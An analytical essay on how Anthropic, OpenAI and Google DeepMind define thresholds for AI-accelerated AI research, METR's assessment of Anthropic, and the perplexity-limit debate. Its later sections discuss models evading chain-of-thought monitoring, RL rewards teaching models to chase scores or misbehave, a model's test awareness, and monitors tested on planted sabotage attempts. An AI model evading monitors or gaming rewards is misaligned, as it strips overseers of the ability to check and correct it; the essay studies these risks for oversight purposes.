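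Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such AI could help build a better successor, which would speed up research further. Defences against hacking or biological weapons might then fall behind, and people would have less time to understand each new model.

Each company judges for itself whether it has reached its threshold. If it decides that it has, it may have to delay a product, spend more on security or answer to regulators. But it may also have reasons to want to reach that conclusion. In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would presumably like to hear that its research is accelerating.

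### What the three companies wrote

Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) paraphrases the threshold wording Anthropic adopted in July 2026. Anterola and colleagues reproduce the wording used by OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Twice the baseline | Five times the baseline | "Substantially accelerating" |
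| Baseline | The fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Historical rates" |
| Duration | One year, going by a note to the April version | "Several months" | Not stated |
| AI's part | Automation is a plausible cause | The model causes the speed-up | The speed-up results from using the model |
| Whether an expected speed-up counts | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |

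OpenAI's threshold requires a "generational" improvement, such as the one from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for "several months". Its example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. This is fairly concrete, but the company decides what to call a generation, and "several months" could mean three or nine. Google DeepMind gives no number, so one judge could count a 30% speed-up as substantial while another required a tripling.

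Anthropic gives a clear number, but someone still has to decide when AI began to contribute "much" and how confident the company must be before it "expects" a doubling.

Doubling the overall rate of progress can also require algorithms to improve three times as fast as before. In an example from Anthropic's April version, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so their product grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of progress into one, for 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 81/3 = 27-fold, which used to take three years.

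Researchers would have to speed up even more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose the rate at which they improve algorithms is proportional to the square root of the product of their labour and the computing power for experiments. Tripling the rate without extra computing power then takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra uses this kind of model and gets a range of four to nine times. She raises it to perhaps ten for today's researchers because the easiest improvements have already been made.

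Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Still, if Cotra's model is even roughly right, a threshold based on researchers' productivity would have been reached much earlier than one based on the rate of progress.

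### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels in March 2025, according to a note quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering. The lower level is reached when AI could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level when it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and algorithms described above.

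Up to version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, the baseline for the higher level was the rate of progress between 2018 and 2024. By late April it was the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and by July it was the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic lists five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

These changes can affect whether a company has reached the threshold. Suppose that progress ran at 10 points a year for four years and then at 16 points a year for two, all before AI contributed much. The average is 12 points a year, so doubling the average rate means reaching 24 points a year, while doubling the fastest sustained rate means reaching 32. A company that gains 28 points a year has passed the threshold under the first baseline but not the second.

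A good argument for the higher baseline is that a long average would count an earlier speed-up that had nothing to do with AI's help. The April wording is the hardest to check because nobody can observe how fast a company would have progressed without AI. A baseline with dates, like the original one, is the easiest for outsiders to check.

### A proposed common threshold

Anterola and colleagues look for a minimum that all three companies have already implicitly accepted, so that outsiders can compare and audit the companies. They propose that AI has crossed the threshold if it makes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

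They chose three months because it makes OpenAI's threshold equivalent to Anthropic's in one respect. If normal progress is r points a year, a company that doubles its speed for a year gains an extra

(2 − 1) × r × 1 = r

and a company that moves five times as fast for three months gains an extra

(5 − 1) × r × 1/4 = r

Both end up one year ahead of the trend. OpenAI's version requires faster progress in a shorter time, so Anterola and colleagues treat it as the minimum.

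This minimum has a serious gap. A company that doubled its speed and kept it there for four years would end up four years ahead of the trend without ever crossing the common threshold. Anthropic's own threshold is meant to catch this kind of sustained doubling.

To measure progress, the proposal uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can take in harder benchmarks as old ones saturate. Anterola and colleagues considered METR's time horizon but thought it was too close to saturation. They fit a trend line to a company's past scores to get its normal rate, r₀. They then compare the newest leading model with a predecessor at least three months older:

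r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old)

Here C is a model's index score and t is its release date. The company has crossed the threshold if r/r₀ is 5 or more.

They tested this on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 in a test of the same kind 134 days earlier, so the score rose at a rate of 43.6 points a year. For the normal rate, they used the rise from 122 to 138 between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The recent rate was about 2.7 times the normal rate, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. Crossing it in three months would have required a rise of more than 20 points.

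The normal rate in this test depends on only two models. The ratio would have been 2.4 if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored two points higher and 3.0 if it had scored two points lower, both above two but not close to five. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses different benchmarks from Epoch AI's, so an outsider could not have recalculated them from Epoch AI's published figures.

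A high ratio does not show that AI caused the speed-up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, but said this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether computing power also jumped, and argue that much faster progress calls for extra precautions whatever the cause.

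They also acknowledge that their measure lags. A company makes the gains in a new model before that model can help with research, so any further speed-up from using it will appear only in later scores. A company could also delay a release to keep its measured rate down, and only an audit of its internal models would reveal this.

### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

Anterola and colleagues insist on measuring the normal rate of progress over a fixed period. If the baseline period keeps moving forward, progress can speed up enormously without ever crossing a threshold.

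Suppose that progress speeds up by 20% each year.

| Years after the start | Rate, compared with the year before | Rate, compared with the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 6.2 |

If the pace of progress rises 20% a year, comparing each year only with the year before never gives a ratio above 1.2, even though progress after ten years is about six times as fast as in the first year (1.2¹⁰). With the first year as a fixed baseline, progress would cross a threshold of twice the baseline pace after four years and five times after nine.

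A longer moving baseline doesn't solve the problem. If people compare each year with the average of the previous five, the ratio is always about 1.67, still below two.

Anthropic's July baseline stays fixed only if nobody changes the date on which AI is said to have begun contributing much. Someone could decide in 2028 that AI had contributed little before 2027, include the fast years in the baseline, and no longer find a speed-up. People can also honestly disagree about the date. Epoch AI links the acceleration it found on three metrics to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If people developed these models with little help from AI, the faster progress that followed arguably belongs in the baseline.

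### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent over eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

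METR estimated that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate, which also drew on evidence it could not publish, was a speed-up of around two times, though it said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends on several choices.

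| Choice of data or method | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse Anthropic's scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Leaving out unreleased models can also affect the apparent trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in speed.

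A company could therefore find a defensible analysis to support a low figure or a high one, whichever it wanted to report. METR at least had little reason to favour a high figure, because its team had not expected much acceleration, which Mowshowitz was surprised to find.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

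This figure shows why the wording about AI's part matters. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. By this simple division, AI alone would have raised the rate to only 1.72 times the old one. If a rule required AI to double progress by itself, the overall rate would have to reach 2.25 times the old one at the same 80% share. Anthropic's rule requires only that AI's automation of research could plausibly explain the doubling, and a share of 80% easily meets that standard.

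Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so METR's estimate, like its time horizons, may not apply to messier work.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

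METR lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full report, says the missing parts include both the reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI and much of the other evidence that progress had accelerated. Mowshowitz says the missing parts also include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether progress can keep accelerating.

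Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help every other company do the same. But the redactions mean that outsiders cannot check half of the threshold. They can use the index scores to judge whether progress has doubled, but they have to trust METR and Anthropic on whether AI was the cause. In April, the public had to take Anthropic's word that people were responsible for the gains in Mythos Preview. In November, it had to accept, without seeing the evidence, that AI was now the main cause.

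METR's access makes this much better than relying on a company's claims alone. But METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another reader with the same access might reach a different conclusion.

### From "not yet" to "met"

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the new threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

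METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), staff agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

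Something similar had happened with biological weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic had set a limit of 2 in advance for how much a model could improve people's scores in trials, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97. Anthropic gave no confidence interval, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates, so nobody could tell whether the model was below the limit.

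In early November, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI research. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, the company amended the prospectus to say it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

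One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because this one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in public | Not yet double |
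| August | Anthropic, in private | Just below double, plausibly above |
| 5 November | METR | Models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold |
| 6 November | Cotra | The threshold seems to have been crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on Mythos 5.2 | Not met by this model, with uncertainty |
| 10 November | Anthropic, on its research as a whole | Met, on expectation |

Part of the disagreement is about how certain a company must be before it declares a threshold met. Treating METR's interval as a rough spread of probabilities around 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that the true speed-up is above two. That is enough for a company that declares the threshold met once the chance passes 10%, but not for one that waits for 50%. Anthropic's wording, as Cotra paraphrases it, includes no such figure. A low figure makes sense for an early warning, since missing a dangerous acceleration is probably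 much worse than preparing too soon.

Counting expected progress is a sensible way to avoid a late warning. If Anthropic had to observe a full year of doubled progress first, it would spend that year building faster and faster systems without the extra precautions. But a company's expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than its past scores. METR saw forecasts for a future model, while the public has seen only the conclusion.

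Anthropic may have acted out of caution, declaring the threshold met before its own observations required it to. Or, by citing future models, it may have avoided admitting that the August verdict was wrong. Little more than a week passed between "may imminently meet" and "met", and outsiders can't tell whether the evidence, the forecast or the outside pressure had changed.

### Vague commitments and late revisions

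Company safety commitments are often worded too vaguely for forecasters to tell what would count as breaking them. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic promised security that would make attackers without government backing "unlikely" to steal a model, but it gave no probability. In an earlier framework, OpenAI said it would "focus our efforts" on safety if a model became dangerous enough, which could describe almost any amount of work.

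The research threshold is better, but a forecasting question based on it would still have been hard to resolve. If a question had asked in June whether Anthropic would cross its threshold for AI research by 1 November 2026, a judge who relied on the company's statements would answer no, but one who relied on METR's data could answer yes. The question would also have needed to specify a version of the policy, because Anthropic adopted a new one in July.

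Critics also object that companies revise commitments when keeping them is about to become burdensome. OpenAI's removal of its persuasion category was one example. Anthropic's early policy contained a much more demanding commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it as a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before AI reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this unilateral promise in February 2026, about nine months before it announced that it had met its threshold for AI research.

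Anthropic treated hacking similarly. In May 2025, it wrote in version 2.2 of the policy that AI able to automate sophisticated cyber attacks might pose serious risks, but that the exact threshold was not yet clear. Version 3.0 removed the category without setting a threshold, as Anterola and colleagues point out. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which later completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in six of ten attempts. Anthropic still tests for hacking ability, but the policy doesn't commit it to any action based on the results.

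The companies' best defence is that they wrote the early thresholds before anyone knew what to measure. When Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0, it said it had learned the policy's benefits and shortcomings from more than two years of experience. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic admitted capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. This is believable, because in 2023 nobody had an index of general ability or a good way to measure how much AI speeds up research. A company that kept a badly worded threshold just to look consistent would be measuring the wrong thing.

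That defence justifies better measurements, but not weaker promises about what a company will do once it reaches the threshold. Outsiders could tell these two kinds of change apart more easily if, at every revision, the company applied the old and new wording to the same models and published both results. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic could have reported its speed-up against both the 2018–2024 baseline and the new one. If the speed-up had met the threshold only against the old baseline, readers would have known that the new wording had postponed the decision.

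## Perplexity as a proposed common limit

So far, each company judges itself against its own thresholds. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that all companies use a single measure, *perplexity*, which shows how well a language model predicts text. It also proposed limits that none of them would cross until they could monitor their systems better. Anthropic replied twelve days later with its own figures and several objections. The companies have not yet agreed on the measure or on any limit.

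### How perplexity and loss work

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Companies first train it to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, a stage called *pretraining*. To see how well it predicts, they give it text it didn't see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The *cross-entropy loss*, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

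loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the correct i-th token. Lower values of both measures are better.

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 0.4 has a loss of −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, and a perplexity of 1/0.4 = 2.5. It is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. A model that gives half of the correct tokens a probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.2 has the same loss, because the geometric mean of 0.8 and 0.2 is also 0.4. The loss therefore doesn't show which parts of a text a model predicts poorly.

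Perplexity also depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total negative log probability of 230. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.92 and 1.15. Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing the total by the number of characters instead.

The choice of text also matters. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Paloma* that evaluations commonly report perplexity on one large body of text, even though that text mixes very different kinds of language. Their benchmark measures how well models predict 546 kinds of English text and code.

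### Pachocki's case for one measure

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, and Pachocki thinks progress in training better compressors is the key to understanding AI progress. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), OpenAI has tracked perplexity internally since at least 2019, and Pachocki prefers it to standard benchmarks because they are open to interpretation and companies can game them. Benchmarks also saturate quickly, while perplexity has stayed the same measure for years.

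OpenAI published its models' losses from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on a fixed collection of its own source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level. The two middle columns below convert the losses, on the assumption that they use natural logarithms.

| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
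|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Over 45% | Large gains in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 2.0 | 50% | Further transformative abilities |

The labels were added after the losses were known. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale. The last row is a real prediction, but Pachocki doesn't know which abilities to expect and thinks there may be no tests for them yet, so almost any impressive result from a model at 0.69 would seem to confirm it. To make it a proper milestone, Pachocki would have to name at least one task that models at 0.73 fail and models at 0.69 should manage.

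The measure also missed a lot of past progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning models. The loss began to fall quickly only with GPT-5.3.

Pachocki admits that reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. He also acknowledges that perplexity isn't tied to any practical task, that companies measure it on different texts, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

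That last problem makes it hard to space the limits sensibly. No model can predict text perfectly, because some of what people write is unpredictable. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the loss that better models could eliminate (0.06 of 0.16). If the lowest possible loss is 0.30, the same fall removes only 13%. Limits that look evenly spaced could therefore be separated by very different amounts of progress.

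### Limits that depend on monitoring

Pachocki proposes *common limits*, set using perplexity and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone, and they would then set the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

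Pachocki is in a hurry because he thinks research on pretraining could see a rapid series of results as early as 2027, as mathematics already has, and he doubts that work on monitoring would keep up. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to math problems that researchers had worked on for years appeared one after another in a single chat thread.

An earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), explains why monitoring matters so much to the proposal. It calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its safety training works, but reports that the company can rely on this monitoring less and less, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even without writing out any reasoning.

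This is a better argument for perplexity as a limit than for perplexity as a general measure of progress. A monitor can read a model's long written reasoning, but may see only the answer when the ability comes from pretraining. A limit on loss would restrain the ability that is harder to monitor, so the fact that loss doesn't capture written reasoning is less of a fault than it first appears.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed more broadly that companies agree on evolving limits to how smart AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as confidence in the safeguards grows and as people become more capable. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence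 to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), Altman and Brockman think people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding.

Perplexity fits this broader goal poorly because it has no useful human reference point. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. By that standard AI passed people years ago, long before it could do most of their work. If a company reports that its loss has fallen from 0.76 to 0.73, readers can't tell from that how far its model exceeds people at other tasks.

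### Anthropic's figures

Mowshowitz thought perplexity was highly useful despite its faults, and called on Anthropic to publish its own scores or explain why the measure was bad. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), did both in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published losses for Anthropic's models going back to the first Claude.

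Kaplan also scored many of the models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the reply.

| Model | Loss on its own company's scale | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
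| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company tests its models on its own code and in its own units, so Anthropic's much lower losses don't mean that its models predict text better. Kaplan thinks outsiders can therefore compare only the shapes of the two curves.

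Even percentage declines in loss are hard to compare, because the lowest possible loss may differ between the two companies' code. OpenAI's loss fell by 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 24% from Claude 1 (0.313) to Fable 5.2. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60 on OpenAI's code and 0.10 on Anthropic's, OpenAI would have removed 59% of its avoidable loss and Anthropic only 36%. Other minimum values could put Anthropic ahead.

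Costa's suggestion for linking two versions of a benchmark would help here too. If both companies ran the same dozen open-weight models on their private code, outsiders could roughly convert a loss on one company's scale to the other's.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool. A company can measure it before the second stage of training and use it to forecast how strong a model will be. He also considers it a better guide to ability than the amount of computing used in training. Laws in California and New York define the most advanced models partly by whether their training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that led the field. Lawmakers had set a clear number in advance, but more efficient training made it a poor proxy within a few years.

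He first objects that a limit on loss misses the gains from *reinforcement learning*, the second stage of training, in which a model tries tasks and the company rewards good results. In the table, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their index scores differ by 22 points. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

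Conversely, METR calculated in late November that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a similar acceleration in its index scores. So nobody can convert a given fall in loss into a given rise in ability.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how it winds down pretraining, train the model partly on a different objective, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training data. None of this need harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. To lower its index score, however, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor would be more likely to notice.

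A small change to the model can have a large effect on the loss. Take the model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.4, and suppose it now gives one token in a hundred a probability of only one in a million. Its loss becomes

0.99 × 0.916 + 0.01 × 13.8 ≈ 1.05

The model is just as good on the other 99% of the text, but its loss has gone from about GPT-4's level to worse than GPT-3.5's. If it gives even one correct token a probability of zero, its loss is infinite.

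The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Kaplan offers some evidence from four models that went through the second stage at the same time. In an automated audit where lower scores mean less misbehaviour, the smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the strongest, at 2.67.

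Four models is a very small sample, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test, which may partly explain its good behaviour. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) notes that Kaplan himself calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial.

Pachocki fears that stronger pretraining will produce models that can do dangerous things without writing down any reasoning, while Kaplan fears that heavier reinforcement learning will produce models with the wrong goals. Kaplan concedes some of Pachocki's case. OpenAI has found that models with a lower loss can do more tasks without written reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote when asked to. Kaplan responds that better pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring.

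A company could make this disagreement more concrete by training two models to the same index score, one with strong pretraining and light reinforcement learning and the other with the reverse, then measuring how often each model misbehaves and how often monitors catch it. Without published results of this kind, neither company has shown that its preferred limit targets the more dangerous kind of progress.

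### How much a limit would slow progress

If companies stopped reducing perplexity, their models would still improve through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Ivanov estimates the size of this improvement in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Epoch AI had published index scores for all of them, and their developers had also released the versions from before the second stage of training.

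Ivanov measured each of these earlier versions on web pages, code and other text, all of it newer than anything the models had seen in training, and adjusted for differences in how they split text into tokens. He then fitted a formula to the results:

index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The last term measures how fast scores rise over time among models with the same loss, which was 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models had been gaining 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this result carried over to the leading companies, a strict limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

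Ivanov thinks it is far from certain that the result carries over. The leading models are closed, and their developers might respond to a limit by putting all their effort into reinforcement learning, which no developer in his sample had reason to do. Developers of open-weight models may also have trained them on answers from stronger closed models, which would have raised their scores without any change in pretraining. They could rely on this less if a limit slowed the closed models too.

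Kaplan's figures suggest that closed models can improve much faster than 6.9 index points a year at a fixed loss. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 in less than a year, and Anthropic gained 10.5 between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in eight months. But both periods include the arrival of reasoning models, a change that may not happen again, whereas all of Ivanov's models could already reason. His 52% is a reasonable starting estimate, but its interval understates the uncertainty about OpenAI and Anthropic because it covers only the error within his sample.

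Slowing progress by half might still be worthwhile. The safety benefit depends on whether companies use the extra time to improve monitoring, and on whether the progress that continues is the kind they can monitor.

### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but add an index of the finished model's ability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Anthropic had already begun to publish related figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives estimates of how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

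Using several measures makes each one harder to game, but it also brings back a problem from medical trials with many outcomes. If companies don't say in advance what happens when the measures disagree, they can later emphasise whichever one lets them continue. If a limit applies only when a model passes every measure, a company can avoid it by holding its model back on just one. But one faulty test could stop every company if passing any single measure triggers the limit. Either rule is workable if companies write it down before they know their next model's results.

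The index isn't a fixed scale either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 138 in the version of Anthropic's index that Anterola and colleagues used, but 140.5 in Kaplan's figures, so anyone setting a limit of, say, 190 would have to specify the version. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their publicly available configuration, which makes the three-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra hard to interpret.

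### Choosing and checking the measure

OpenAI and Anthropic had each seen their own models' results before OpenAI chose perplexity and Anthropic recommended a broader set. That doesn't make either choice wrong, because the limits would apply to future models. Perplexity also has an advantage over a new benchmark because researchers had used it for decades before anyone thought of it as a limit, so nobody designed it to suit a particular company.

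Which companies a limit favours depends mostly on how the companies set it. If everyone used one scale and one number, the company with the best pretraining would have to stop first, and the others could catch up. If each company promised not to go below its own current loss, the leaders would keep their lead. In both cases, a company that is unusually good at reinforcement learning would be held back less than one that relies on pretraining. OpenAI and Anthropic already have internal models with lower losses (0.732 and 0.225, respectively) than any model they have released, so a limit at the level of their public models would come too late unless they agreed to stop using the internal ones.

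OpenAI measured its figures on code that it keeps private. This stops rivals from training on the code, which is an advantage after what happened to SWE-bench Verified, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the collection is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the recent fall in loss could be partly an artefact of newer models training more heavily on code. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text, which came with GPT-4o. Ivanov's estimate hardly changed when he used web pages instead of code, which eases the concern about code somewhat.

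Outsiders can't measure a closed model's loss, because companies release only the finished model and not the version from before reinforcement learning. An evaluator inside the company could measure it fairly easily by running that earlier version once over an agreed text. Establishing whether the company had raised the loss on purpose would be much harder, because the evaluator would need to examine how the company trained the model.

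Pachocki wrote in September that third-party auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce safety standards, and both companies have since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them. The rules on what evaluators can publish would matter as much as their access. For rivals to trust a common limit, there would need to be more openness than Anthropic allowed METR in November. At a minimum, evaluators should be free to publish every loss they measure, even if the company objects.

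Evaluators could also avoid private test data. One organisation could collect new text every few months, as Ivanov did, measure every company's models on it and report the loss per character. Each collection would be too recent for any model to have trained on, and the organisation could measure the same few open-weight models each time for comparison. Someone would still have to decide how much of the text should be code, fiction or scientific papers, and could publish those proportions beforehand.

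The milestone that would allow companies to move past a limit needs more work than the measure. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring" could describe almost any new technique. A more exact version might require a monitor to catch at least 99 of 100 planted sabotage attempts, written by an outside group, while raising a false alarm in no more than one honest task in a thousand. Without such a criterion, companies could agree on a precise limit and still have no agreed way to tell when they may move past it.
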